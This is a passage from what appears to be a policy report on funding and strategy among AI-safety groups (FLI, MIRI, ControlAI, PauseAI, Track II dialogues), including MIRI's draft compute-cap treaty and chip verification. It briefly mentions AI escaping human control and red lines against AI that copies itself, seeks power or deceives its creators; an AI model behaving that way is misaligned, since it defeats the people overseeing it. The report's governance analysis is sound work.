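FLI answered the charge of naivety by citing biological weapons, which several countries had programs to develop around 1970 and which international law now bans. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban and then secretly expanded its program, so the example is less reassuring than FLI suggested. A prohibition on AI would face the same risk of secret violations.

FLI's early grants ranged widely. Those in Kindora's list include:

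- $8.3 million in three grants to the Improve the News Foundation, for better information and "truth-finding tools"
- $750,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, to study how AI affects global risk
- $619,861 for university research on the consequences of nuclear war
- $1.1 million to launch a platform for conserving biodiversity

The fellowships in US–China AI governance deal most directly with the race between the two countries. According to the Future of Life Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*, each fellow receives five years of tuition, a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, and $10,000 for research expenses. FLI wants fellows to study how to prevent a race in which countries cut corners on safety. They might ask why the United States shared some but not all of its nuclear safety technology with rivals, or how third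 countries could reduce tension. FLI's reading suggestions include research that counts against its own hopes, arguing that arms control for military AI is unlikely because inspectors can't easily tell a military system from a civilian one.

The program is small. FLI lists five fellows in the classes of 2025 and 2026, whose stipends would cost about $1 million over five years, before tuition. FLI spent almost six times as much on marketing in 2025 alone. It will take no new fellowship applications in the fall of 2026 while it reconsiders the program, and has given no date for resuming. The pause also applies to its technical fellowships, so FLI isn't singling out the China work.

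FLI's newer grants are meant to reach the public. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* describes support for:

- Organized Intelligence, a "faith-informed" project in Utah on what AI means for human beings
- a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project at an institute that studies marriage and child-rearing
- HITRECORD, which makes film and television, for online material about AI's dangers
- "Unmasking AI," a reporting project on the relationship between large technology companies and governments

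These grants fit a wider search for conservative allies after the change of government in Washington. FLI didn't publish the amounts, so it is unclear whether most of the $26.7 million went to churches and filmmakers. The same list includes research on AI risk and a fellowship for people starting policy careers in Europe.

### Amodei's case for the entente

Dario Amodei bases his case for the entente strategy on a fear that many AI safety advocates underrate. If powerful AI brings overwhelming military strength, the first government to control it may be able to impose its will on everyone else, and that government may not be a democracy.

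Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, deny them to adversaries, build quickly and use AI for "robust military superiority," which he called the stick. The carrot would be an offer to share the benefits of AI with any country that supports the coalition's plan to promote democracy. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated and eventually be better off giving up the competition.

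The plan has two strengths. It doesn't depend on Beijing keeping a promise that nobody can check, and it gives the lead a purpose. Amodei says even a temporary advantage might be enough, and a country that is ahead can at least take some time to work on safety. The best outcome he hopes for is an "eternal 1991," in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

### Tegmark's argument against it

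Tegmark replied in October 2024 with *The Hopium Wars*, which starts from his view that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. His argument doesn't require a particular date. Forecasts of AGI had moved from decades away to perhaps a few years, while control had turned out to be harder than researchers expected. He thought most alignment work trained models not to say bad things rather than to have good goals. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other software, and thought research on aligning such combinations had hardly begun.

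Tegmark also objected to "scaling quickly" in Amodei's plan. He argued that if the West hurries, China will almost certainly hurry too, and both will neglect safety in order to win. Since neither can control what it is building, he argued, everyone will lose, including the country that gets there first. Tegmark pointed out that Amodei and other supporters of the strategy agree that AI could escape human control but predict that they will prevent this. He challenged them to publish a plan for doing so.

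Tegmark's alternative was to build controllable "tool AI" as fast as possible under national safety standards. A company would have to quantify its product's risks and prove it safe before selling it, as drug companies do. Regulators expect a nuclear reactor's risk of meltdown to be below one in a million per year, and Tegmark wanted similar figures for AGI. Until someone could supply them, nobody would be allowed to deploy AGI or develop versions that might be uncontrollable.

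Although Tegmark puts cooperation first, he didn't think the United States and China had to begin with a treaty. In his view, each would adopt standards out of self-interest, because neither government wants one of its own companies to build something that overthrows it. The two countries could then harmonize their rules and jointly press the rest of the world to follow. Tegmark called the result a "detente."

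### Replies to Tegmark

Many of the best replies came from readers on LessWrong. One of them, Akash, asked what the United States should do if China clearly refused to cooperate. Tegmark answered that each country would hold back out of self-interest, even without an agreement. In the most damaging reply, another reader objected that leaders might accept some risk of losing control if the alternative was the other side's victory. They could also impose strict standards on consumer products while secretly building AGI for the military.

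The earlier two-state example supports the objectors. Even with a 90% risk of catastrophe, a state whose rival is racing has an expected payoff of 5 if it races too and 0 if it holds back. Tegmark's claim holds only if leaders regard disaster as almost certain, or if a second racer greatly increases the danger and a rival's victory would be tolerable. He conceded that American and Chinese leaders didn't yet see the payoffs as he did, and he blamed a disinformation campaign. Until they do, restraint requires an agreement that each side can verify, which Tegmark had initially hoped would be unnecessary.

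A reader, Noosphere89, thought the main dispute was about which disaster is more likely. Someone who considers permanent dictatorship much more probable than loss of control has a reason to accept Amodei's gamble. Tegmark replied that building AGI would still be crazy without a convincing way to control it. He argued that both countries could keep developing powerful tools, and that nuclear deterrence would discourage either from trying to conquer the other. This is a decent answer unless tool AI can produce a decisive military advantage, in which case the countries would race to build tools instead.

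Readers also took up the challenge to present a plan for alignment. Noosphere89 proposed training AI on large amounts of data about human values before it becomes very capable. Tegmark answered that the proposal had no proofs or numerical limits on risk, which engineers demand even for airplanes. Noosphere89 thought several imperfect safeguards together might be good enough. Another reader argued that because plausible plans exist, AGI is "not clearly a suicide race," although this doesn't justify rushing. That seems right, and it is a stronger objection to Tegmark's certainty than to his policy.

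Critics of Tool AI argued that if a tool is by definition something people can control, a promise to build only tools assumes that the problem of controlling AI is already solved. It is also unclear how to treat general assistants. One reader pointed out that even an obedient assistant could write the code for an uncontrollable system. Tegmark agreed that regulators would have to ban unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones, so much depends on where they draw the line.

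Enforcement may be the hardest problem in the long run. A reader named Nathan expected the cost of training a dangerous system to keep falling until small data centers, and eventually home computers, could do it. To maintain the ban, governments would have to inspect smaller and smaller machines, as well as each other's secret military sites. He doubted they would do this, however frightened they were.

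Tegmark's essay works better as criticism than as a plan. Anyone who wants to build AI quickly should be able to explain how they will control it, and Amodei's outline doesn't explain this. But Tegmark didn't show that two governments that distrust each other would each stop on their own.

### The letter, the statement and the declaration

FLI's public statements are much simpler than this debate. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't quickly agree to one, but no leading lab paused. It described the labs as locked in an "out-of-control race" with each other. It didn't mention China, so it didn't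 address American worries that a pause would help Beijing.

The October 2025 statement is shorter and more demanding. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Those conditions might never be met, whereas the labs could have satisfied the 2023 letter by pausing for six months. The statement lists "national security risks" among the dangers of superintelligence, which matches Tegmark's argument that the technology itself threatens the nation. It does not mention a race between countries or a way to stop a state that refuses to comply.

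In March 2026 FLI joined about 40 other organizations in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for humans to remain in charge of AI. The endorsers are an unusual mixture that includes the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America, as well as ControlAI and Pause AI, which campaign for a halt. Organized Intelligence, which FLI had funded the year before, also endorsed it. The grant doesn't prove that FLI bought the endorsement, because FLI had good reason to fund people who already agreed with it.

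The declaration's title sets humans against machines rather than one country against another, so a teachers' union and a church can both support the declaration without having a view on China. This framing is a sensible way to build a large American coalition, but an official who thinks restraint means surrender to Beijing will still want to know what China would do.

### Buterin's objections

On March 13, 2026, Buterin said on X that he didn't agree with everything FLI did, according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*. He was tired of posts that used his old donation to link him to FLI's policies.

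Buterin objected partly because he thought FLI had moved away from the plan it showed him in 2021 and turned to cultural and political campaigning. That plan covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, along with work to promote peace and help people find out what is true. CryptoPotato reported that FLI defended this by saying that the approach of AGI had changed the situation and that it needed to counter the AI companies' lobbying money.

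FLI's accounts partly support Buterin's claim. Its marketing budget grew sixfold between 2023 and 2025, and the 2025 grants focused far more on public opinion than the 2021 program did. But political work wasn't new to FLI. Its highest-paid employee in 2021 was its director of US and international policy, and one of the earliest grants in Kindora's list paid for advocacy on the European Union's AI Act.

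More fundamentally, Buterin worried that campaigns backed by "big money pools" can produce solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile," even if nobody intends it. He argued that rules making AI models or DNA synthesis machines refuse dangerous requests are fragile because people find ways around them. Governments might respond by banning open-source AI or putting one approved company in charge. He warned that such approaches "make the rest of the world your enemy."

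MEXC reported that he also thought AI safety would lose people's trust if it came to look like a geopolitical power play. That criticism obviously applies to hawks, but it also applies to Tegmark's plan, because two superpowers jointly forcing their AI rules on everyone else would look like a power play to people in India or Brazil.

Buterin prefers to fund defenses. His approach, which he calls "d/acc" (defensive acceleration), favors open technology that protects people no matter who builds dangerous AI. COINTURK NEWS gave air filtration, early detection of pandemics and secure computer hardware as examples. Buterin recently committed about $40 million to such work, nearly as much as FLI spent in 2025. None of it requires an agreement with China, and most of it would be as useful there as in the United States.

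Buterin's disagreement with FLI depends largely on which danger is most likely. Better air filters would help against terrorists with an engineered virus, and secure chips would help against hackers. Both would help much less against an AI smarter than the people who design the defenses, which is what FLI wants to prohibit. But Buterin's fear of authoritarian enforcement is hard to dismiss, because it is close to the LessWrong reader's prediction that inspectors would eventually check home computers.

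Buterin still agreed with parts of FLI's broader mission and set out similarities as well as differences between his views and FLI's, according to PANews' *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin clarified his position on his donation* (2026). He also shares FLI's dislike of international rivalry. CoinCentral's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From Future of Life Institute* reports that he considers global trust essential for cooperation on new technology, which is close to what FLI wrote when it announced his gift in 2021.

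Buterin's criticism could embarrass the Future of Life Institute (FLI), but it could not take away its funding. FLI describes his 2021 gift as "unconditional" and says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. He gave up control of the tokens when he sent them, and the largest share of the proceeds traceable through tax filings went to a foundation whose directors were all also directors of FLI.

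## Donors behind campaigns for a halt or a treaty

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave about $15 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then a technical research group. MIRI now campaigns for a binding halt. Two younger organizations, ControlAI and PauseAI, want much the same thing. ControlAI briefs lawmakers one at a time, and PauseAI organizes volunteers and protests.

The known donors to campaigns for a halt or a treaty are mostly individuals and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy supported MIRI's research for years but isn't among the known donors to its campaign. Yet the campaign's largest known gift came from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants.

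### The three organizations and their money

MIRI spent its first two decades mainly on technical research into building very capable AI without disaster. Around 2022 it turned to warning governments and the public. In September 2025 its president, Nate Soares, and its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. MIRI (2025) reported that the book reached seventh on the New York Times nonfiction list. The book also won praise from a retired three-star general and several former National Security Council directors, which suggests that even campaigners for a halt want the security establishment's approval.

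MIRI has about seven people in communications and a separate team that works out how governments could carry out a halt. It expected to spend $7.1 million in 2025 and about $8 million in 2026. For several years it funded itself largely from savings. In 2024 it took in $1.53 million and spent $6.51 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — Revenue* and *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — Annual Cash Burn*.

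In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million. About 350 people gave $1.8 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million, on condition that other donors match it. In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to close the gap, and Moskovitz's $10 million arrived soon afterward, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Moskovitz supplied 61% of the $16.3 million total.

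ControlAI, founded in October 2023, wants an international prohibition on developing superintelligence. It had fewer than 15 staff in 2025. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour wrote its appeal to large donors, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*. They ask for $50 million a year, roughly half of what CSET received from Open Philanthropy in total. They think this would give ControlAI about a 10% chance of winning a ban, and that $500 million a year would give it about 30%. They admit these probabilities come mostly from gut feeling.

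ControlAI's appeal for donations doesn't disclose its current donors or budget. In the United States, ControlAI is a 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that can lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. It invites individuals to give $100,000 or more and isn't set up to take small donations, so it presumably depends on a few rich people or institutions.

PauseAI has much less money. Its global organization, a Dutch foundation with groups in more than 15 countries, wants a treaty that pauses work on the most advanced general-purpose AI. It reported €715,000 in donations through December 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI — annual-revenue*, and by mid-2026 it had only enough money to last until October. PauseAI US, a separate charity with its own leadership, took in $288,319 in 2024. It demands "a pause on frontier AI development until it is safe to proceed."

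PauseAI US is small enough that one gift can matter a great deal. Its account on Manifund, a website for charitable grants, shows a $90,000 donation from around the end of 2024, but the transaction list doesn't name the donor. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave more than twice as much in 2026. Its grant notice, *PauseAI US* (2026), describes the purpose as public awareness and "responsible AI development," and warns against building powerful AI before anyone can make it safe. PauseAI US describes itself in stronger terms. Most of FLI's funding still comes from the proceeds of Buterin's tokens, so this money probably came from him originally too, although he has publicly distanced himself from FLI's campaigning.

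| Recipient | Donor | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Open Philanthropy | about $14.8 million | 2016–2020 |
| MIRI | Vitalik Buterin | about $15 million | 2021 |
| MIRI | About 350 individuals | $1.8 million | December 2025 |
| MIRI | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.6 million | 2025 matching grant |
| MIRI | Anonymous | $2.9 million | January 2026 |
| MIRI | Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million | early 2026 |
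| ControlAI | Undisclosed in its appeal | undisclosed | – |
| PauseAI US | Unnamed Manifund donor | $90,000 | around the end of 2024 |
| PauseAI US | Future of Life Institute | $200,000 | published May 2026 |

The British branch raised even less. PauseAI UK reported about £13,000 from individuals over two months.

Donors may have harmless reasons for staying anonymous, such as keeping a job at an AI company. But a campaign that claims to speak for the public invites questions about who funds it, which it can't fully answer while its donors stay hidden.

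### Open Philanthropy's absence and Moskovitz's gift

Open Philanthropy now avoids MIRI, but it used to fund it. The two older sums in the table come from Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) — Total Funding Raised*, a record the wiki checked but could not verify. If they are roughly right, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI almost as much as Buterin did. Both gave while MIRI still did mostly technical research. When MIRI began its 2025 fundraiser, it said it didn't know how many past funders would support its new work.

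Open Philanthropy probably didn't follow MIRI into campaigning because Luke Muehlhauser worried about sign uncertainty, though this is an inference. Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action will help or harm. A campaign for a halt backs a single policy, which could be enormously valuable if nobody can make superintelligence safe in time, but harmful if it binds only the countries that would have been careful anyway. Muehlhauser ran MIRI before he became a grantmaker, so he was familiar with its arguments.

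Coefficient Giving's stated preference for democracies keeping their lead also fits badly with MIRI's plan. MIRI's researchers concede that their proposed agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI." Tallinn would put cooperation first, so his support for MIRI is consistent with his public statements.

Individuals can also give out of conviction, without having to justify a grant to colleagues. A MIRI employee said the organization doesn't publish exhaustive lists of its outputs and spending because it sees itself as mainly asking one of two kinds of donors for money. These are presumably people who already accept the argument and don't need detailed measurements. The law may also matter, because the United States heavily taxes private foundations such as Good Ventures on grants they earmark for lobbying, which is much of what ControlAI does.

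With Moskovitz's gift, both his side and Tallinn's have now funded work toward a halt. His $10 million gift was more than six times the size of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's. MIRI thanked him by name but didn't mention Coefficient Giving or give a reason for the donation. He may have changed his mind about a halt, disagree with his grantmaking staff, or want to support several strategies because he doesn't know which will work.

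### Lawmakers, amendments and protests

ControlAI has the most measurable results, partly because it designs its work around numbers. It asks British lawmakers for a meeting, explains the risk of extinction, and invites them to sign a statement. By May 5, 2026, 125 had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. About three staff members did this over 16 months. Roughly half of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting.

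lgonza and a co-author, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, compared this record with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, a climate campaign of similar size, had recruited about 45 parliamentarians a year, while ControlAI recruited about 94. The comparison comes from sympathizers, who belong to a group that works with ControlAI and who let ControlAI comment on their draft. Even so, 125 signatures is a lot for a subject that few politicians had heard of.

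The statement they signed is considerably weaker than ControlAI's demand, as it calls for Britain to introduce "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" and doesn't mention a prohibition. It also warns that superintelligent AI would "compromise national and global security," and ControlAI describes its supporters as lawmakers who recognize superintelligence as a national-security threat. This national-security framing treats the technology itself as the threat and supports restraint.

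Two debates in the House of Lords followed. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the government shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. It would also require the government to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored the amendment. The emergency power falls well short of a halt, and the House of Commons had not considered the amendment by May.

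ControlAI has mostly met backbenchers, but ministers negotiate treaties. In an evaluation, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Miotti and colleagues argue that their cause has few natural opponents, because almost nobody wants to die, and therefore needs less money than most. The number of industry meetings suggests that it already has well-funded opponents. A minister can also accept that the danger is real and still want Britain or its allies to develop the technology first.

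One ControlAI employee briefed 89 Canadian lawmakers in about half a year. Parliamentary hearings followed, at which MIRI's Malo Bourgon and FLI's Max Tegmark testified. In the United States, ControlAI has met 18 members of Congress and spoken with more than 90 congressional offices, and its supporters, most of them American, have sent over 200,000 messages to lawmakers.

The other two organizations, MIRI and PauseAI, have fewer measurable results. Members of Congress have told MIRI that its book influenced their thinking. PauseAI drew about 300 people to a march in London in February 2026, which was probably the largest AI safety protest up to then.

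### What MIRI's draft agreement would ban

MIRI's researchers have also drafted an agreement they would like governments to sign. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium modeled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is far more detailed. David Abecassis, a MIRI researcher, also criticized Eric Schmidt's deterrence plan for drawing its red line too late.

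The draft sets its limit earlier and on something easier to measure, the computation used to train a model. This is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
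| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and consent from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would have applied to models that companies were already building. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model of the time, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. People could have kept using existing models, and officials could have made exceptions for work such as medicine and self-driving cars.

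The draft also restricts research on more efficient training, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea," but they think it is unavoidable because each year better algorithms cut the computation needed to train an equally capable model to about a third. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 3.7 × 10²², well inside the permitted range. Without the restrictions, inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers, as one of Tegmark's readers predicted. The draft has no fixed end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades.

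### Tracking chips and checking compliance

Computation is convenient to limit because it requires physical chips, and few companies can make the best ones. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to make them. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data center. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

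Governments would also have to find the chips that already exist. Within 120 days, each country would declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and place it in a facility open to inspection. Private owners could retain ownership of their chips and use them remotely.

The choice of 16 follows from the training limits. Under favorable assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared group of chips just below that size could train small models, but training a banned one would be very slow.

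Intelligence agencies can spot a data center with 100,000 chips from its size and power use, and probably one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000 and think anything below 100 may be quite difficult to find. For small sites, their proposal relies on sales records, police work and informers. A cheater might hide many small clusters and try to link them, which is one reason for the restriction on research into training across scattered sites.

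Inspectors at declared sites would check what the chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure power and heat, or repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also slow the connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. Where these methods weren't good enough, the chips would have to stay switched off.

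Secret research needs less equipment, so the draft relies on people to reveal it. American and Chinese officials would interview AI researchers and place auditors in some organizations. Anyone who reported a violation could get asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough that governments could keep track of many of them.

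The draft agreement's procedure for surprise inspections has a serious weakness, because either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the agreement's Executive Council approved the inspection by consensus, and those two countries would at first be the council's only members. The draft models its inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Each government would still run its own intelligence operation and draw its own conclusions from a veto, but that would be much less reassuring than an inspection.

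### States that stay out or leave

Countries outside the agreement would generally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members could keep both, under supervision, which would give other countries a reason to join. A country that tried to build superintelligence anyway would first face sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. The other members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression.

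This is close to Schmidt's deterrence plan and carries the same danger of starting a war between nuclear powers. The main improvement is that states would agree in advance on what they may not build and would have inspectors to help avoid false alarms. A signatory could withdraw after a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and other countries could still attack it if it then pursued superintelligence. As Scher and colleagues acknowledge, North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions.

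They don't expect governments to accept all of this at once. They suggest starting with a joint American and Chinese declaration, hotlines and information exchanges, then testing inspections before either country gives up anything important. These steps are much more plausible than the full agreement, and the early ones would be useful even if the rest never happened.

### The objection from cheating

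Critics say that a government could run a secret project, and that a halt would then let the least careful country win. Campaigners agree that a unilateral halt is a poor plan. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. For this reason, MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI all call for an international agreement.

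Imperfect inspections can deter cheating. The arithmetic is the same as for sabotage in Schmidt's deterrence plan. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a chance of detection just above 41% makes cheating a bad bet, provided that a cheat who gets caught ends up with nothing.

Deterring a calculating government is easier than stopping a determined one. The government most likely to cheat is one that thinks the risk is small, and if MIRI is right about the danger, a single secret project that succeeded would kill everyone. A verification system that catches three cheats out of four would therefore be inadequate, though it would be excellent for most arms control. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might someday have to choose between tolerating a suspected secret project and leaving the agreement so they can build superintelligence themselves.

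Their best reply is that the current race is worse, because nobody has to hide and every company can use as many chips as it can buy. An agreement that forced cheaters to work slowly, with fewer chips and in constant fear of informers, would reduce the risk even if it didn't eliminate it. This is persuasive to anyone who thinks the race will probably end in disaster. People who think the risk is a few percent have much less reason to accept foreign inspectors, limits on research and the threat of airstrikes.

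The same goes for the objection that the agreement would encourage authoritarian government, which Buterin has raised against AI restrictions in general. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but answer that superintelligence controlled by perhaps ten people would be far more dangerous to freedom.

### Whether China would join

Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They expect this to change once leaders understand the danger. MIRI has also compiled statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures, going back to 2017, as evidence that China wants to coordinate on AI. The collection is useful for answering the claim that China refuses even to talk, but wanting to discuss global rules for AI is very different from wanting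 to stop building it.

Miotti and colleagues argue that countries' interests coincide as long as superintelligence carries a significant risk of extinction. If China still stayed out of an agreement, Miotti and colleagues would rely on a coalition powerful enough to deter China. That would mean threatening a nuclear-armed state, which is very different from an agreement in which China helps run the inspections.

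After Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for an AI slowdown, a Reuters reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry for its view. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied on September 14, 2026, that everyone should promote the "open and inclusive development of AI." He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only get in the way of good global governance, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"*.

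Guo's answer was three sentences about American businessmen, and he was not responding to MIRI's draft or to an offer from the US government. He also criticized competition and endorsed global governance, which is consistent with the statements MIRI collected. The answer is still bad news for the campaigners, because their argument depends on Beijing coming to share their fear, and its spokesman treated that fear as part of the problem.

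China also has reason to distrust the draft even if it accepts the risk of extinction. The draft would restrict research on better AI chips while China is still behind in making them, and it would let the United States veto any sale of chipmaking machines to China. American hawks would think the agreement gives away their country's lead in AI, while Chinese officials could think it makes the American lead in chips permanent. Negotiators could change those terms, but they would first need to know what Beijing wants in return, which Chinese officials are unlikely to say publicly.

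## Organizations for international dialogue and cooperation

In Track II dialogues, experts from rival states meet without speaking for their governments. These meetings are one way to find out what Beijing would want in return for restraint. The groups that hold them, or brief diplomats on the same questions, want states to agree on safety limits but don't demand a halt. They get very little money. Open Philanthropy's published grants to two of them, the Safe AI Forum and the Simon Institute, total $2.6 million, compared with almost $102 million for CSET.

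### Four organizations and their funding

The Safe AI Forum is best known for running the International Dialogues on AI Safety. It began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that researches AI safety, and had become an independent US charity by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on its board. Open Philanthropy gave the forum $1,167,513 in two grants, which Good Ventures describes only as support for its AI policy work. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists 12-month grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, which are too short for the forum to plan far ahead on that money.

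The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance works in Geneva, near the United Nations offices. It started in 2021 with an interest in all kinds of global catastrophes and narrowed its focus to AI in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. It briefs diplomats in Geneva, runs courses for UN missions in New York, and shows officials what current AI systems can do. It also advised on the design of two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In a review of its first year, the institute argued that the UN has some power to set agendas and considerable symbolic weight. Open Philanthropy gave it $1,461,194 over two years, according to Good Ventures.

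Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing. Its founder, Brian Tse, is a former J.P. Morgan banker (SCAI's *Brian Tse*, 2025). Concordia publishes an English newsletter and an annual report on AI safety in China, and it worked with Shanghai AI Lab, a leading research institute, to write a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI (The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*). It also runs a platform that compares models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* calls the platform the first of its kind in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

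In October 2026 a Concordia delegation briefed OpenAI staff in San Francisco on China's approach to safety. It also met technology companies in New York and Washington (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*). Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia's international work, said the American researchers especially wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did. It is unclear who funds Concordia. As a social enterprise, it can sell services as well as accept donations. People in Washington and Beijing have reason to ask where its money comes from, because it is based in Beijing and briefs American AI companies.

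The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, is much older and larger than the other three. It is separate from the Carnegie foundation that paid for the task force on Soviet warheads. Its China AI Initiative studies Chinese policy. The initiative's co-director, Scott Singer, convenes Track II dialogues, according to his biography in Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Carnegie has its own endowment, so outside grants are a poor measure of what it can spend.

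### From red lines in Beijing to a statement in Venice

Four computer scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023: Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. The group has met five times, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). At the first meeting, Russell said that developers who can't show their systems are safe "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop," according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

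The second meeting, in Beijing in 2024, produced a list of red lines against developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves on their own, seek power, or deceive their creators. The meeting left open how to enforce them, so the Safe AI Forum and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, brought scientists and governance experts to Venice from September 6 to 8 to work on enforcement. IT-Online named some of the participants, none of whom could make commitments on behalf of a government. Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton had all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins study how to govern technology.

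They published a consensus statement, which also appeared in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. (Noema is the Berggruen Institute's own magazine.) It made three proposals:

- National safety authorities should prepare for emergencies together through an international body, with plans for reporting incidents.
- Developers should have to show their own governments that a system won't cross the red lines.
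- Independent researchers should develop ways to verify claims about safety.

States could enforce common standards by denying market access to companies that violate them. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the statement's status as "enacted," although the statement is not binding.

Several official Chinese texts later contained similar ideas. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, its self-described counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The Venice group had urged states to encourage such institutes, but Britain and the United States already had them, so China could have taken the idea from them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that China had also begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks and the need for international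 coordination. The dialogues may have encouraged this, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

At the next meeting, in Shanghai, Hinton and more than 20 others signed a statement on July 25, 2025, that called for safety tests before release, including tests by outsiders, according to NetEase. The World AI Conference opened in the same city right afterward and released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* noted that the plan had detailed safety proposals but that nobody knew how China would carry them out. The statement came too late to have been the source of the plan, although earlier conversations with the same scientists might have been.

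Emergency preparedness is the proposal that has most plausibly reached official policy. A Chinese standards body issued guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, although Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that they barely mentioned the most advanced systems. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for early-warning and emergency-response systems to "keep AI under human control." The proposal to use market access as a penalty has made less progress. Two years after Venice, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, was still asking countries to exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements.

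### Chinese law and American suspicion

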